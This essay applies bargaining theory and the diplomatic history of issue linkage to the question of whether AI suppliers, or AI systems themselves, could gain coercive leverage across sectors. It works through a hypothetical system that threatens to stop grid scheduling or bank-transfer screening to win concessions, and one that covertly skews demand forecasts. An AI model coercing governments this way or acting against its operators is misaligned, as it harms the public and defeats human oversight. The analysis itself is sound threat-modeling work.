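# Issue linkage across sectors as a source of coercive power for AI systems

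## What it means for an AI system to have leverage across sectors

Issue linkage is a bargaining tactic in which one side makes its actions on one issue depend on what the other side does on another. For example, a government might hold up a fishing agreement until its neighbour signs a border treaty. AI systems may create a new opportunity to use this tactic. If several sectors of an economy rely on the same AI system, whoever directs its work could threaten to withdraw it from one sector to win a concession in another. They could not do this with a system confined to one sector, because they would have no service in another sector to withdraw.

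Leverage here means the ability to get a concession by threatening to cause harm or to withhold something needed. The holder may be the AI system itself, the company that supplies it, or a government with authority over that company. The target is the person, firm or government that the holder wants a concession from.

Nearly all the theory behind this claim concerns states and firms. Economists and political scientists worked out how bargainers divide gains and how countries turn trade into pressure, and their data come from trade between countries. Applying this theory to AI means inferring that a service performed by an AI system works in bargaining much as a shipment of oil or a supply contract does. The inference is fairly modest when a company or government holds the leverage, but much larger when the AI system itself does, because the system would also need aims of its own and a willingness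 to pursue them through threats.

### One system, two sectors

An integrated AI system is one AI agent, or many copies of one model under common direction, doing work that several sectors rely on. If two firms license the same model and each run their own copy, the copies form an integrated system only if someone can give orders to both.

Some developers already describe AI systems as working across several fields. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a study written mostly at Google, defines such assistants as agents that plan and carry out actions for a user "across one or more domains", and warns against relationships that rest on "material dependence". That warning mainly concerns a person's relationship with an assistant, so applying it to a whole country that depends on one system in two sectors extends it considerably.

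Suppose a foreign company supplies an AI system that schedules a country's power grid, deciding hour by hour which power stations run and how much each supplies. The same system screens bank transfers and blocks those that look fraudulent. The company wants a concession over the grid, such as an exclusive contract for many years, and the national government refuses. If the company only did the grid work, it could threaten only to stop scheduling. Because it also screens transfers, it can threaten to stop that too, which would leave the banks to choose between releasing transfers unchecked and holding them all.

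The target here is the national government. A grid operator with no stake in the banks would have little reason to give in to a threat against payments. Linkage needs a target that is harmed in both sectors, or one that can be pressured by those who are harmed. Even then, the second threat may add less than it seems to, since the government might have conceded just as much to the first alone. Economists have modeled when combining threats gains something. In their models of joint threats, one party threatens to withdraw from several relationships if the target refuses a demand in any one of them.

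### Threats, offers and coercion

Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* gives the usual distinction between threats and offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a point of comparison, which the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the modern debate, called the baseline. It can be statistical (what one would normally expect to happen) or moral (what morality requires). In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, since the slave would normally be beaten, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, since morality requires that the slave not be beaten at all. Nozick counted it as a threat because the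 slave would prefer the moral baseline.

Whether withdrawing a service counts as a threat depends largely on the baseline. Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) discusses a merchant who raises prices, which leaves customers worse off than they were but only makes them a poorer offer. A supplier who asks for more money when the payments contract comes up for renewal resembles that merchant. A supplier who stops screening halfway through the contract, when the banks both expect the service and have a right to it, is making a threat on either of Nozick's baselines.

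Linkage produces an awkward case between these. Suppose the contract lets the company withdraw from payments on proper notice, and the company says it will do so unless the government gives way over the grid. Kiener describes a family of views on which a proposal can be illegitimate even though the threatened act is permissible, because the act and the demand are unduly connected. Blackmail is the standard example. Anyone may report a crime, but on these views it can be illegitimate to threaten to report it unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial. The company's proposal has the same structure. Whether the connection is undue in a commercial dispute is a moral and legal question.

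The answer does not settle how much leverage the company has. The views that Kiener calls non-moralised are more useful for that purpose. On these views, coercion is getting someone to act by force or the threat of harm, whether or not the coercer has a right to do so. A police officer's lawful order to drop the gun or be shot is therefore coercive, just as a robber's demand for money is. Most theorists add that the attempt must succeed, so a robber does not coerce a victim who refuses, or one who believes the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. Leverage does not require success, because a holder may have it and never use it, or use it and misjudge the target.

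Coercion also differs from persuasion and manipulation, which can win the same concession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes the concept as having two faces, a technique the coercer uses and a reason for the coerced person to act. A threat can supply that reason only if the target sees it, whereas manipulation often depends on the target not noticing it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI system is trying to change them, as one mark of manipulation, and cites earlier work that uses it to distinguish manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. In the example, an AI system would be persuading officials if it gave them an accurate study showing that an exclusive contract would cut costs, and manipulating them if it quietly skewed demand forecasts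 so that they believed they needed the contract. Evidence that an AI system can persuade or manipulate is therefore not evidence that it can coerce.

### What each side has if talks fail

The disagreement point is what each side is left with if bargaining fails. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates its importance with the sale of a house. Aruna will sell for anything above £50,000 and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates a surplus of £20,000 to divide. If they are equally patient, they will probably settle on £60,000. Now suppose a sudden rise in the housing market might end the talks, in which case Aruna would gain £3,000 by selling to another buyer and Mohan would gain £7,000 by buying elsewhere. Neither will accept a smaller gain from their own deal, so the price must lie between £53,000 and £63,000. An even split of the remaining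 £10,000 puts it at £58,000. If Aruna's fallback were £8,000 instead, the price would have to lie between £58,000 and £63,000, and an even split would put it at £60,500.

The arithmetic generalises. Write S for the surplus, a for Aruna's fallback and m for Mohan's. If they divide equally whatever is left after both fallbacks, Aruna gets

a + (S − a − m)/2 = (S + a − m)/2.

Her share depends on the difference between the two fallbacks. She gains as much when Mohan's fallback falls by a pound as when her own rises by a pound, and she gains even from a change that lowers both fallbacks, if it lowers Mohan's more. This is why the side that loses less from a breakdown gets better terms, and why a threat that would hurt the side making it can still improve that side's terms. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which the parties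 can use threats.

In the house example, though, the market ends the talks, so nobody has to choose to end them. A threat to walk out moves the other side only if the person making it would prefer walking out to the deal on the table. Muthoo gives the example of an employee who earns £65,001 and demands a raise because another firm has offered £65,000. The employer can ignore the demand. In another example, a corrupt policeman can report a thief who has stolen a million dollars. The policeman gets only half a million, however terrible the prison sentence would be, because both of them know he would gain nothing by reporting the theft.

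A large potential loss for the target is not enough on its own to create leverage. A company that would lose all its income from a country by leaving could lack leverage over it, however badly the country needed the company's system.

A temporary stoppage works differently from a permanent exit. Muthoo distinguishes an outside option, which a side takes by ending the negotiation for good, from an inside option, which is what each side receives while the dispute lasts. When neither side has an attractive outside option, the inside options decide the terms, so the target's losses during the stoppage directly affect the outcome. In the example, the more dangerous proposal may therefore be to suspend screening until the government agrees, and then resume it. This would work only if the company could bear the stoppage more easily than the government could.

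An AI system that does more of a country's work does not necessarily gain more leverage over it. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, bases a bargaining model on the idea that whoever has the bigger share of a deal loses more if it breaks down, and so has less reason to be tough. A supplier with lucrative contracts in both electricity and banking can hurt the government in more ways than a supplier in one sector, but it also loses more if the relationship ends.

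### Dependence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman applied this asymmetry to the world economy. He argued that trade can create dependence, and through it influence and even domination. One party depends on another to the extent that it would lose if the other stopped dealing with it. Eichengreen (2026) explains Hirschman's "influence effect" as a dominant state's ability to arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. In terms of the formula, the state shifts the difference between the fallbacks in its favor years before anyone makes a demand.

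*International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) finds that when relations between countries worsen, governments adjust their trade to build up power for the disputes they expect. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), China has outsized influence over its trading partners under the paper's framework, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. The framework measures how much pressure a country could apply by threatening to disrupt trade, not how many concessions it has won. Still, the results suggest that size is a poor guide to leverage. By inference, the same caution applies to AI companies, since a large supplier may have less leverage than a small one that is harder to replace.

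In the 1970s, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished a country's sensitivity to a cut-off from its vulnerability to one. A country is sensitive if the cut-off hurts it before it has had time to respond, and vulnerable if the cut-off still hurts after it has changed its policies and found substitutes. Suppose a country uses one AI system to screen bank transfers and schedule power stations. If the screening stops, transfers pile up or fraud gets through that day, so the country is highly sensitive to losing it. But the country is not very vulnerable if the banks can bring back their old software and hire reviewers. It may be both sensitive and vulnerable to losing the scheduling if the engineers who once did it by hand have retired and nobody trained their successors.

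A short suspension exploits a target's sensitivity, while a permanent withdrawal relies on its vulnerability, which the target can reduce in advance. Muthoo notes that Margaret Thatcher had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year's supply of coal before facing the miners' union, which made a strike much easier to withstand. Nobody can stockpile decisions about tomorrow's payments, so the nearest equivalent for an AI service is a second system on standby, or people who still know how to do the work. Both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

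Leverage can depend on position in a network as well as on whether others have substitutes. Whoever controls a hub, a point through which most of a network's traffic passes, can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) and learn about them from that traffic (the panopticon effect).

### Who holds the leverage

In the example so far, the company has made the threat. Bargaining theory fits a company well, since Muthoo's players can be organisations or individuals, and wage talks between firms and unions are a standard example. But the theory cannot provide evidence about the company's position. Someone would have to show that one supplier has both jobs, that stopping either would hurt, and that the company would risk its reputation with every other customer by linking the two jobs.

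The government of the company's home country might want something quite different, perhaps support in a border dispute, and it could ask for this without owning or running the system. Hirschman argued, as Liu and Yang restate him, that a state can interrupt trade because it controls its borders and has authority over its citizens and firms. Of the three holders of leverage, this one has the strongest evidence about the actor, because that evidence comes from the behaviour of states. Applying it here still requires inferring that an AI service can be treated like the goods in the trade data.

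An AI system may lack any of the traits that the theory assumes a bargainer has. It would need to prefer some outcomes to others, foresee how the government will respond, and be able to stop work against the wishes of the people who run it. Kiener notes that almost all theorists require a person or group to exert coercion and exclude mere circumstances, so an outage that happens to frighten officials into a concession would not count. An AI system is neither a person nor a mere circumstance. Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent helps here because it makes no claim about minds or moral status. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One of the tests they review is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood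 to benefit.

That test would distinguish a threat from a malfunction, but it is a definition, not evidence that AI systems make threats. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system with an incentive to influence people will not necessarily act on it. Being deployed in both the grid and the payments network could at most give a system that incentive.

The three holders can hinder or help one another. A company may be able to restart a service that its AI system has stopped, and a government may forbid the company to do so. Such a ban can strengthen a threat. Muthoo describes how union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to, and concludes that the side that would lose more by backing down tends to do better. A company under orders from its own government could truthfully tell the target that it is not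 free to switch the screening back on.

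## Issue linkage in bargaining between states

Most evidence on issue linkage comes from diplomacy, where governments link issues through both promises and threats. Researchers have tested promises much more than threats, but an AI system's leverage over several sectors would rest on threats.

### How two failed deals can make one agreement

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the highly publicised linkage attempts of their time looked like efforts by a country that was dominant on one issue to extend its dominance to others. They used the economics of exchange to propose another motive. Countries have different priorities, so combining issues in a package can let them complete deals that would fail separately.

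Suppose two neighbouring states, Northland and Southland, are negotiating a fishing agreement and a border treaty. Northland has the larger fleet and would take most of the catch. The border treaty would give Southland a valley it has long claimed. In arbitrary units, the gains and losses are as follows.

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing agreement alone | +5 | −3 |
| Border treaty alone | −2 | +6 |
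| Both together | +3 | +3 |

Southland would reject the fishing agreement on its own, and Northland would reject the border treaty on its own, but both sign the package. Northland could instead have paid Southland 4 for the fishing agreement, leaving each 1 better off. But voters may object to a government that sells fishing rights for cash, so Northland can compensate Southland with a concession on another issue.

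Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding issues can create a zone of possible agreement (the set of deals that every side prefers to no deal), but can also shrink or destroy one. If Southland insists on adding an extradition treaty that is worth −4 to Northland and 1 to Southland, the package is worth −1 to Northland, which rejects it. Dropping the treaty restores the deal. Sebenius also found that one side can use its power to add or drop an issue so that only it gains, and warned that larger packages require more information and can have unforeseen effects.

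The outcome of linkage depends heavily on who assembles the package. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) models a US president who proposes policies that both Congress and a foreign government can veto. Each policy lies on a scale from 0 to 1. On both issues, the foreign government wants 0, Congress wants 1 and the president wants 1/2. Current policy on one issue is 3/4, and Congress blocks any move down. On the other issue it is 1/4, and the foreign government blocks any move up.

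Musgrave then treats the two issues as the axes of a map, and measures each side's dissatisfaction as the straight-line distance between the policy and its ideal point. Current policy is at (3/4, 1/4), and the president proposes (1/2, 1/2). For Congress, whose ideal point is (1, 1), the distance falls from

√[(1/4)² + (3/4)²] ≈ 0.79 to √[(1/2)² + (1/2)²] ≈ 0.71.

The foreign government's distance falls by the same amount, so neither uses its veto. Each accepts a loss on the issue where it was nearly satisfied in return for an equal gain on the issue where it was far from satisfied, and this measure of distance gives the gain more weight. If dissatisfaction were the sum of the two gaps, neither would gain. The president gets what he wanted on both issues. A package can therefore benefit everyone while giving most of the benefit to its proposer.

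Negotiators may also join issues because they believe the issues affect each other. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished tactical from substantive linkage. Tactical linkage joins unrelated issues to extract a concession. Substantive linkage follows from shared knowledge about how the issues are connected, as when governments learn that farm runoff kills fish and begin negotiating farming and fishing together. Fragmented linkage falls between the two and holds a coalition together while its members are still unsure how the issues relate.

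Observers can disagree about whether a link is substantive or tactical. In the 1970s, developing countries proposed a single programme to stabilise the prices of many commodities. Robert Rothstein, whose account of the talks Haas relied on, thought the link was essentially tactical and served only to hold the developing countries together. The same disagreement could arise over the AI system that schedules power stations and screens bank transfers. If its supplier refused to restart the grid work after a security breach until the banks had repaired their copy, the link could be substantive. If the supplier wanted a longer grid contract, the link would be tactical, and the supplier would have a reason to describe it as a security matter. This is an inference from the diplomatic categories, and no one has observed an AI supplier doing this.

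### Where exchange becomes extortion

Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, distinguished three forms of linkage, using games in which two states each choose between two actions. In mutual linkage, both states are stuck with an outcome they like less than an available alternative, and each agrees to cooperate if the other does. Coerced and threat-induced linkage begin when one state has a grievance. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, drew on Stein to describe trade retaliation as a coercion game, in which the aggrieved state adopts a policy that is bad for itself to change the other's choice. In threat-induced linkage, the aggrieved state tries to change that choice merely by threatening such a policy.

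Stein noted that some threats, such as killing hostages, cannot be reversed once carried out, and that this affects whether the target believes them. He also classed relations between the United States and its allies as threat-induced. Other scholars had treated alliances as a problem of sharing costs, but Stein thought the difference in power between the partners changed the situation.

Each side's disagreement point helps distinguish exchange from extortion. Suppose Northland and Southland could also share electricity, worth 2 to Northland and 4 to Southland. Northland says it will share only if Southland accepts the fishing agreement, which costs Southland 3. If Southland agrees, it ends up with 1, better than the 0 it has now.

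Now suppose the two countries already share electricity, and Northland threatens to stop sharing unless Southland accepts the same fishing agreement. Southland again chooses between 1 and 0, but the threat has lowered its disagreement point from 4 to 0, so it gives up 3 to avoid losing 4. With the original package of fish and border, Southland could refuse and keep everything it had.

The case in which the electricity agreement is still unsigned is harder to classify. In *Linkages*, Leebron (2002) discusses a test by the political scientist Kenneth Oye, which counts linkage as extortion if the side insisting on it would gain from cooperating on the first issue whatever the other side did on the second. Northland would gain 2 from sharing electricity whatever happened to the fish, so its demand is extortion by this test. Leebron points out that ordinary trade reciprocity might then qualify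 too, since a country can benefit from lowering its own tariffs but refuse to do so until others lower theirs. He concludes that the line between exchange and extortion depends on the parties' preferences and on the status quo, including who already has a right to what.

The theory implies that an AI supplier is proposing an exchange if it offers to add payment screening in return for a grid contract, but is using extortion if it threatens to stop screening it would otherwise have continued. The two are as hard to tell apart when a contract is about to expire as they are with the unsigned electricity agreement.

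### Nixon, Kissinger and the Soviet Union

The best-known attempt at linkage was President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser Henry Kissinger's policy toward the Soviet Union. During détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s, Soviet leaders wanted arms control, food imports and Western technology. Nixon and Kissinger wanted the Soviets to stop supporting revolutions in the Third World, and tried to make progress on the Soviet goals depend on progress toward that.

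In 1972 the two governments signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and a statement of principles promising mutual restraint. The administration also negotiated a trade agreement that would give Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, the tariff treatment most other countries received. Kissinger pressed privately for Jewish emigration, which rose from about 400 people in 1968 to nearly 35,000 in 1973.

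Congress then added its own link with the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which made the tariff treatment depend on freer emigration. Soviet leaders found the public condition humiliating and rejected the trade agreement. The Soviet Union intervened in Angola's civil war, and later backed Ethiopia against Somalia in the Ogaden War of 1977–78. Zbigniew Brzezinski, national security adviser to President Jimmy Carter, wanted to delay a second arms treaty until Soviet behaviour in Africa changed, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted to keep the two issues separate. In December 1979 Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the United States responded with a grain embargo and a ban on technology transfers.

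The policy had weaknesses that bargaining theory would predict. It depended on Moscow wanting arms control more than Washington did, but the United States also stood to lose from a failed treaty. The promise of restraint was so vague that each government could accuse the other of breaking it. And Nixon and Kissinger could not guarantee the reward, because Congress controlled the tariffs. Brzezinski instead concluded that Washington should have used linkage more consistently. The history cannot show which view is right, because nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done without the policy.

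Nixon and Kissinger had more success with Japan. Between 1969 and 1972 they sought limits on Japanese textile exports, against the advice of the State Department and Nixon's economic advisers. According to Musgrave, they won the limits by linking textiles to the return of Okinawa, then under American occupation. They could have tried something similar with Taiwan, whose textiles posed a comparable threat to American producers, but they resisted every effort to link trade and security there. Musgrave suggests that a president's ability to refuse linkage may matter more than the ability to force it.

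### Evidence from alliances and farm trade

Individual cases can mislead because historians tend to record the agreements that governments reached and neglect the talks that failed. To address this, Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, searched diplomatic histories for failed negotiations over military alliances and combined them with an existing database of successful ones. He then used matching, pairing negotiations that included a trade offer with otherwise similar ones that did not, and compared how often each kind ended in agreement.

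Poast found that between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points. Historians might have overlooked some offers made in failed talks, which would exaggerate the effect. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with the data was 23 points.

However, only 20 of the 308 negotiations in his full data for 1815 to 1945 included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade. Overall, 181 negotiations succeeded and 127 failed. With so few offers, a few different outcomes could change the estimate considerably. When he later applied the same method to 1815–1859, trade offers appeared to lower the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. He advises great caution about that figure because the sample is so small. A plausible explanation is that free trade agreements became an accepted tool of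 European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860, so earlier governments may not have wanted what the offers contained.

His later book on alliance negotiations gives more weight to other factors. According to a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum on international security, talks tend to succeed when the parties' war plans are compatible, and to fail when the plans clash and the parties have attractive alternatives. A good alternative raises a side's disagreement point, so a trade offer has to be worth more to make a difference.

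Davis studied a setting in which governments used both packages and threats. Her data cover 267 cases from 1970 to 1999 in which the United States pressed Japan or the European Union to open its markets to farm goods. She graded each case from 0 to 3 by how firmly the negotiation tied agriculture to industry. Talks about farm products alone scored 0, and the Uruguay Round of world trade talks (1986–1994), in which countries had to accept or reject all the agreements together, scored 3. She also graded the severity of any American threats and classed each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation.

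In the Japanese cases, moving from no linkage to the strongest kind raised the predicted probability of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points (±11), with other factors held constant. Davis attributes this to lobbying by Japanese exporters, who stood to gain from the industrial parts of the Uruguay Round and so had a reason to argue against the farmers. In December 1991, when the head of the trade organisation proposed a single text covering every sector, Japan's export association endorsed it immediately, and Japan later agreed to import rice. In the 1998 talks among Pacific countries, by contrast, each government could set its own pace. Business stayed largely silent, and Japan refused even a small concession on fish. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004), the published version of the research, reports that firm links between agriculture and industry encouraged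 liberalisation in Europe as well.

Most of the cases with the highest linkage score come from one negotiation, the Uruguay Round, and Davis counted each farm product as a separate case. The 70 points may therefore include other effects of the Uruguay Round that her controls did not capture.

The lobbying explanation also implies that foreign pressure can appear stronger than it is. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy as part of an international package. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, found that officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry already privately favoured a stimulus, but had little hope of overcoming opposition from the Finance Ministry and the banks. The package helped them overcome that opposition.

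### How far evidence about offers applies to threats

An offer burdens the state that made it when it succeeds, because the state has to deliver, while a threat does so when it fails, because the state must then carry it out or back down. A target also has more reason to resist a threat than an offer, since giving in to a threat leaves it worse off than before and may invite further demands. Poast's results therefore provide little evidence that threats work. The political scientist James Morrow pointed out that offers are risky too, because the other side may take them as a sign of weakness.

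Davis's research allows a more direct comparison of threats and packages. The American threats in her data were themselves a form of linkage, because the United States threatened to close its market to a country's other industries unless that country opened its farm market. In the Japanese cases, the most severe kind of threat raised the predicted probability of major liberalisation by 38 percentage points compared with no threat, while the strongest package raised it by 70. The effect of a threat also depended on the strength of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, but the effect of a package did not. Given a specific threat, the predicted probability was 15 per cent when the party held 40 per cent of the seats in the lower house, and 74 per cent when it held 60 per cent. Davis argues that a weak government cannot risk angering farmers by yielding to foreign pressure, whereas a package gives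 it supporters as well as opponents.

American threats against Europe had mixed results. In 1992 the European Union compromised over oilseed subsidies after Washington threatened its wine and wheat products, but threats failed to end its ban on hormone-treated beef or its preferences for certain banana suppliers. But American officials chose when to make threats and may have done so in the hardest cases, which would make threats look less effective than they are.

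Michael Tomz, whose work Musgrave reviews, found little support for the idea that creditor countries get borrowers to repay their debts by threatening their trade.

Threats may work better at protecting an agreement than at extracting a new concession. In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) models states that face the same choice repeatedly and shows that they can link punishments across issues, so that cheating on one agreement ends cooperation on another. Poast's research on buffer states, which lie between two rivals, fits this idea. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions than those whose alliances had none, and their allies took advantage of them less often.

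Trager (2024) notes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that negotiations over several issues also reveal what each side is willing to fight for, and that countries often admit to being less determined on one issue than on another. If an AI supplier keeps making concessions in payments to protect its position in electricity, the target government could infer that the supplier would not risk the grid contract for much.

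The evidence from diplomacy gives some reason to expect that a company offering useful services in several sectors could win contracts by bundling them. It gives much weaker support to the idea that the company, or an AI system acting on its own, could win concessions by threatening to withdraw those services.

### Whether power in one field works in another

The political scientist David Baldwin doubted that power transfers easily between fields. In 1979, he contrasted it with money, which is fungible, meaning that its owner can exchange it for almost anything, whereas power has no standard medium of exchange. For example, nuclear bombers may deter a nuclear attack, but they were of little use to the United States in trying to recover the *Pueblo*, a spy ship that North Korea seized in 1968.

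Robert Art replied in 1996 that military power is more fungible than this suggests. He accepted that force is less flexible than money, but argued that a country that protects its allies can get their cooperation on trade and finance, partly through linkage. Baldwin answered that a claim about power means little unless it specifies who can get whom to do what. The Okinawa case partly supports Art, since Nixon used a military occupation to get a trade concession, while the Soviet case supports Baldwin.

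Keohane and Nye raised a related doubt in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They described a condition called complex interdependence, in which societies have many channels of contact, security does not always rank above other issues, and governments rarely use force against one another. Militarily strong states then find it harder to use that strength to win on issues where they are weak, because using force would lose them more than they could gain. They can partly rely on economic strength instead, but businesses and government departments resist having their own interests traded away for someone else's. Weak states can sometimes link issues more easily, by using their votes in international organisations to demand concessions from rich ones.

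Musgrave disputes the assumption in much of the research on linkage that states negotiate as equals. He argues that the United States stood above its allies in an informal hierarchy after 1945 and could often present them with a package to take or leave. Leebron notes that the United States opposed China's entry into the world trade system for years, partly because China's membership would stop Washington from linking trade to human rights and Taiwan.

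The objection about force applies less to AI, since a supplier would be withholding a service the target uses every day. The objection about internal resistance may apply more directly. A company's payments division would not want to lose its customers so that the electricity division could win a contract. An AI system that directed both divisions' work might face no such resistance, but only if its many copies acted as one party. The research on states cannot establish that they would.

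Harrison Wagner identified another limit in 1988, arguing that unequal economic dependence does not automatically give the less dependent country political influence. If that country has already used its advantage to get the best possible price, the other will make a political concession only in return for something, such as a better price. Similarly, an AI supplier that already charges as much as its position in payments allows could use payments to win a concession over electricity only by giving up some of its income from payments. To gain more than this from linkage, it would need leverage it had not already used. In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo calls the equivalent in international agreements "slack enforcement power", which states can move to where they need it by linking separate issues.

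## How joint threats achieve more than separate ones

Suppose a government would give up as much as 10 to keep an AI system running its power grid, but the supplier demands only 3. The remaining 7 is slack, the part of the threat's force that existing demands don't use. A threat confined to the grid leaves this slack unused, but a joint threat can use it to support demands in another sector, because the supplier threatens to withdraw from both sectors if the government refuses a demand in either.

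Economists worked out this logic for companies that keep prices high and states that pressure foreign firms and governments, so applying it to AI suppliers is again an inference.

### Price-fixing in several markets

The idea of pooling slack comes from research on competition. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) studied firms that meet the same rivals in several markets, as airlines do on different routes. Such firms can keep prices high without a formal agreement if each expects that undercutting the others will start a price war. Whether this expectation deters them depends on how much they value future profits, which economists express as a discount factor, δ, the value today of one pound of profit in the next period.

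Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrated the gain from linking markets with a small calculation. Two firms sell the same product and split the profit equally while prices stay high. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole profit once and earns nothing afterwards, so high prices last only if δ is at least 0.5. Now add a slower market in which the discount factor is δ² instead of δ, for example because the firms sell there half as often. High prices there require δ² to be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.707. If the firms treat undercutting in either market as a reason for a price war in both, the two conditions merge into one:

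δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds if δ is at least about 0.618.

Two firms with a δ of 0.65 could therefore keep prices high in both markets if they linked them, but only in the faster market if they treated them separately.

Bernheim and Whinston also found that contact across markets adds nothing when the firms and the markets are identical and unit costs do not change with output. Each market then requires a δ of 0.5, and so does the pair together. The markets either both have slack or both fall short, so one never has slack that the other needs.

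### How joint triggers make promises enforceable

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses similar reasoning to explain the power of a hegemon, meaning a country that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships. Its main model starts with the difficulty of enforcing contracts across borders, rather than with a hegemon threatening to cut anyone off.

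In each period of the model, a firm orders inputs and its suppliers accept or reject the order. The firm then either pays or keeps the inputs without paying, which could mean defaulting on a loan. Courts can recover only part of the bill, so suppliers protect themselves by threatening to stop dealing with a firm that cheats. Under an individual trigger, a supplier never again deals with a firm that cheated it, while under a joint trigger, two suppliers both stop dealing with a firm that cheated either of them.

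Take a firm with two suppliers, J and K. Write g(J) for what the firm would gain by not paying J, V(J,K) for the value today of its future dealings with both suppliers, and V(J) for the value of dealing with J alone. With individual triggers, the suppliers will fill the firm's orders only if it has nothing to gain from any of three ways of cheating:

- cheating J alone: g(J) ≤ V(J,K) − V(K)
- cheating K alone: g(K) ≤ V(J,K) − V(J)
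- cheating both: g(J) + g(K) ≤ V(J,K)

With a joint trigger, a firm that cheats J loses K as well, so it might as well cheat both. The only remaining condition is that the firm must not gain by cheating both suppliers. The firm can therefore place a larger order with K than K would have accepted with separate triggers, provided its dealings with J are valuable enough.

Clayton and colleagues apply this to China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans to developing countries with infrastructure and manufactured goods. A lender has little legal recourse if a foreign government defaults. Suppose, for illustration, that a borrower values future loans at 20 and future supplies of Chinese goods at 30. If a default would end only the loans, the borrower would repay up to 20, so China can safely lend only enough to be owed that amount. If a default would also end the supply of goods, the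 limit rises to 50. In their version of the model, the borrower cannot avoid paying for goods and already buys as many as it wants, so all the extra trade comes from larger loans.

Before a loan is made, a joint threat helps the borrower who faces it, because it makes the promise to repay believable to lenders. An AI supplier could use a joint threat in the same way. It might refuse to install its payment-screening model on a government's own computers, for fear that officials would copy the model and stop paying. If the government would also lose its grid system by copying the model, the supplier might take the risk. Both sides would gain, and the supplier could then ask for a share of that gain.

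### How the hegemon takes its share

In the model, the hegemon offers each target a take-it-or-leave-it contract. The contract joins the triggers and requires a concession in return, such as a payment or a change in what the target buys. A target that rejects the contract keeps its existing dealings, with the triggers unchanged. It will therefore accept only if it gains at least as much from the extra trade as it loses by making the concession.

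Clayton and colleagues define the hegemon's Micro-Power as the largest cost the target would accept. If larger loans are worth an extra 6 to the borrower, China can demand concessions that cost the borrower up to 6. These might be a mark-up on the goods, an above-market interest rate, or a political concession such as not recognising Taiwan. If China takes all 6, the borrower is no better off than without the package.

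A joint threat that strictly raises the target's profits is a pressure point, and without one the hegemon has no power over the target in this model. Many joint threats are not pressure points. In *Supplement to "A Framework for Geoeconomics"*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger prove that, for a firm whose profit from each input does not depend on the others, joining threats creates a pressure point only if slightly loosening the limit on its orders would be worth more to the firm with one supplier than with another. If both suppliers limit its orders equally tightly, the joint threat changes nothing, just as linking identical markets changes nothing for firms that fix prices.

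Under their Proposition 1, it is weakly optimal for the hegemon to join every threat it feasibly can. The proof starts with any contract that leaves some threats separate and replaces it with one that has the same trades and payments but joins all the threats. Joining threats only removes conditions, so the same trades remain possible and the target still accepts. The result is only "weakly" optimal because the hegemon loses nothing by joining threats but may also gain nothing. The hegemon can feasibly join only threats over relationships that involve its own firms or foreign firms that buy from them.

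The proposition depends on everyone being able to see who broke an agreement. Thomas considers two markets that each have a one-in-four chance of a slump, where firms cannot tell a slump from secret undercutting and so respond to either with a price war. If firms treat the markets separately, they fight in neither with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16, and in both with probability 1/16. If a slump in either market starts a price war in both, the chance of fighting in both rises to 7/16. Thomas notes that this rule is too simple, but his full model also contains cases in which linking markets does not raise profits. A joint threat over the grid and payments could go wrong in a similar way if the supplier mistook one ministry's slow approval for a refusal and stopped both services.

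Micro-Power measures the cost to the target. Clayton and colleagues use Macro-Power for the value of the target's actions to the hegemon's country as a whole. The two can differ widely, as in the American campaign against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In their model, Huawei's technology becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. When the United States persuades some European firms to drop the technology, it becomes less attractive to others, including firms that the United States could not have pressured directly. Each firm considers only its own cost when it gives in, but the United States benefits from the whole shift.

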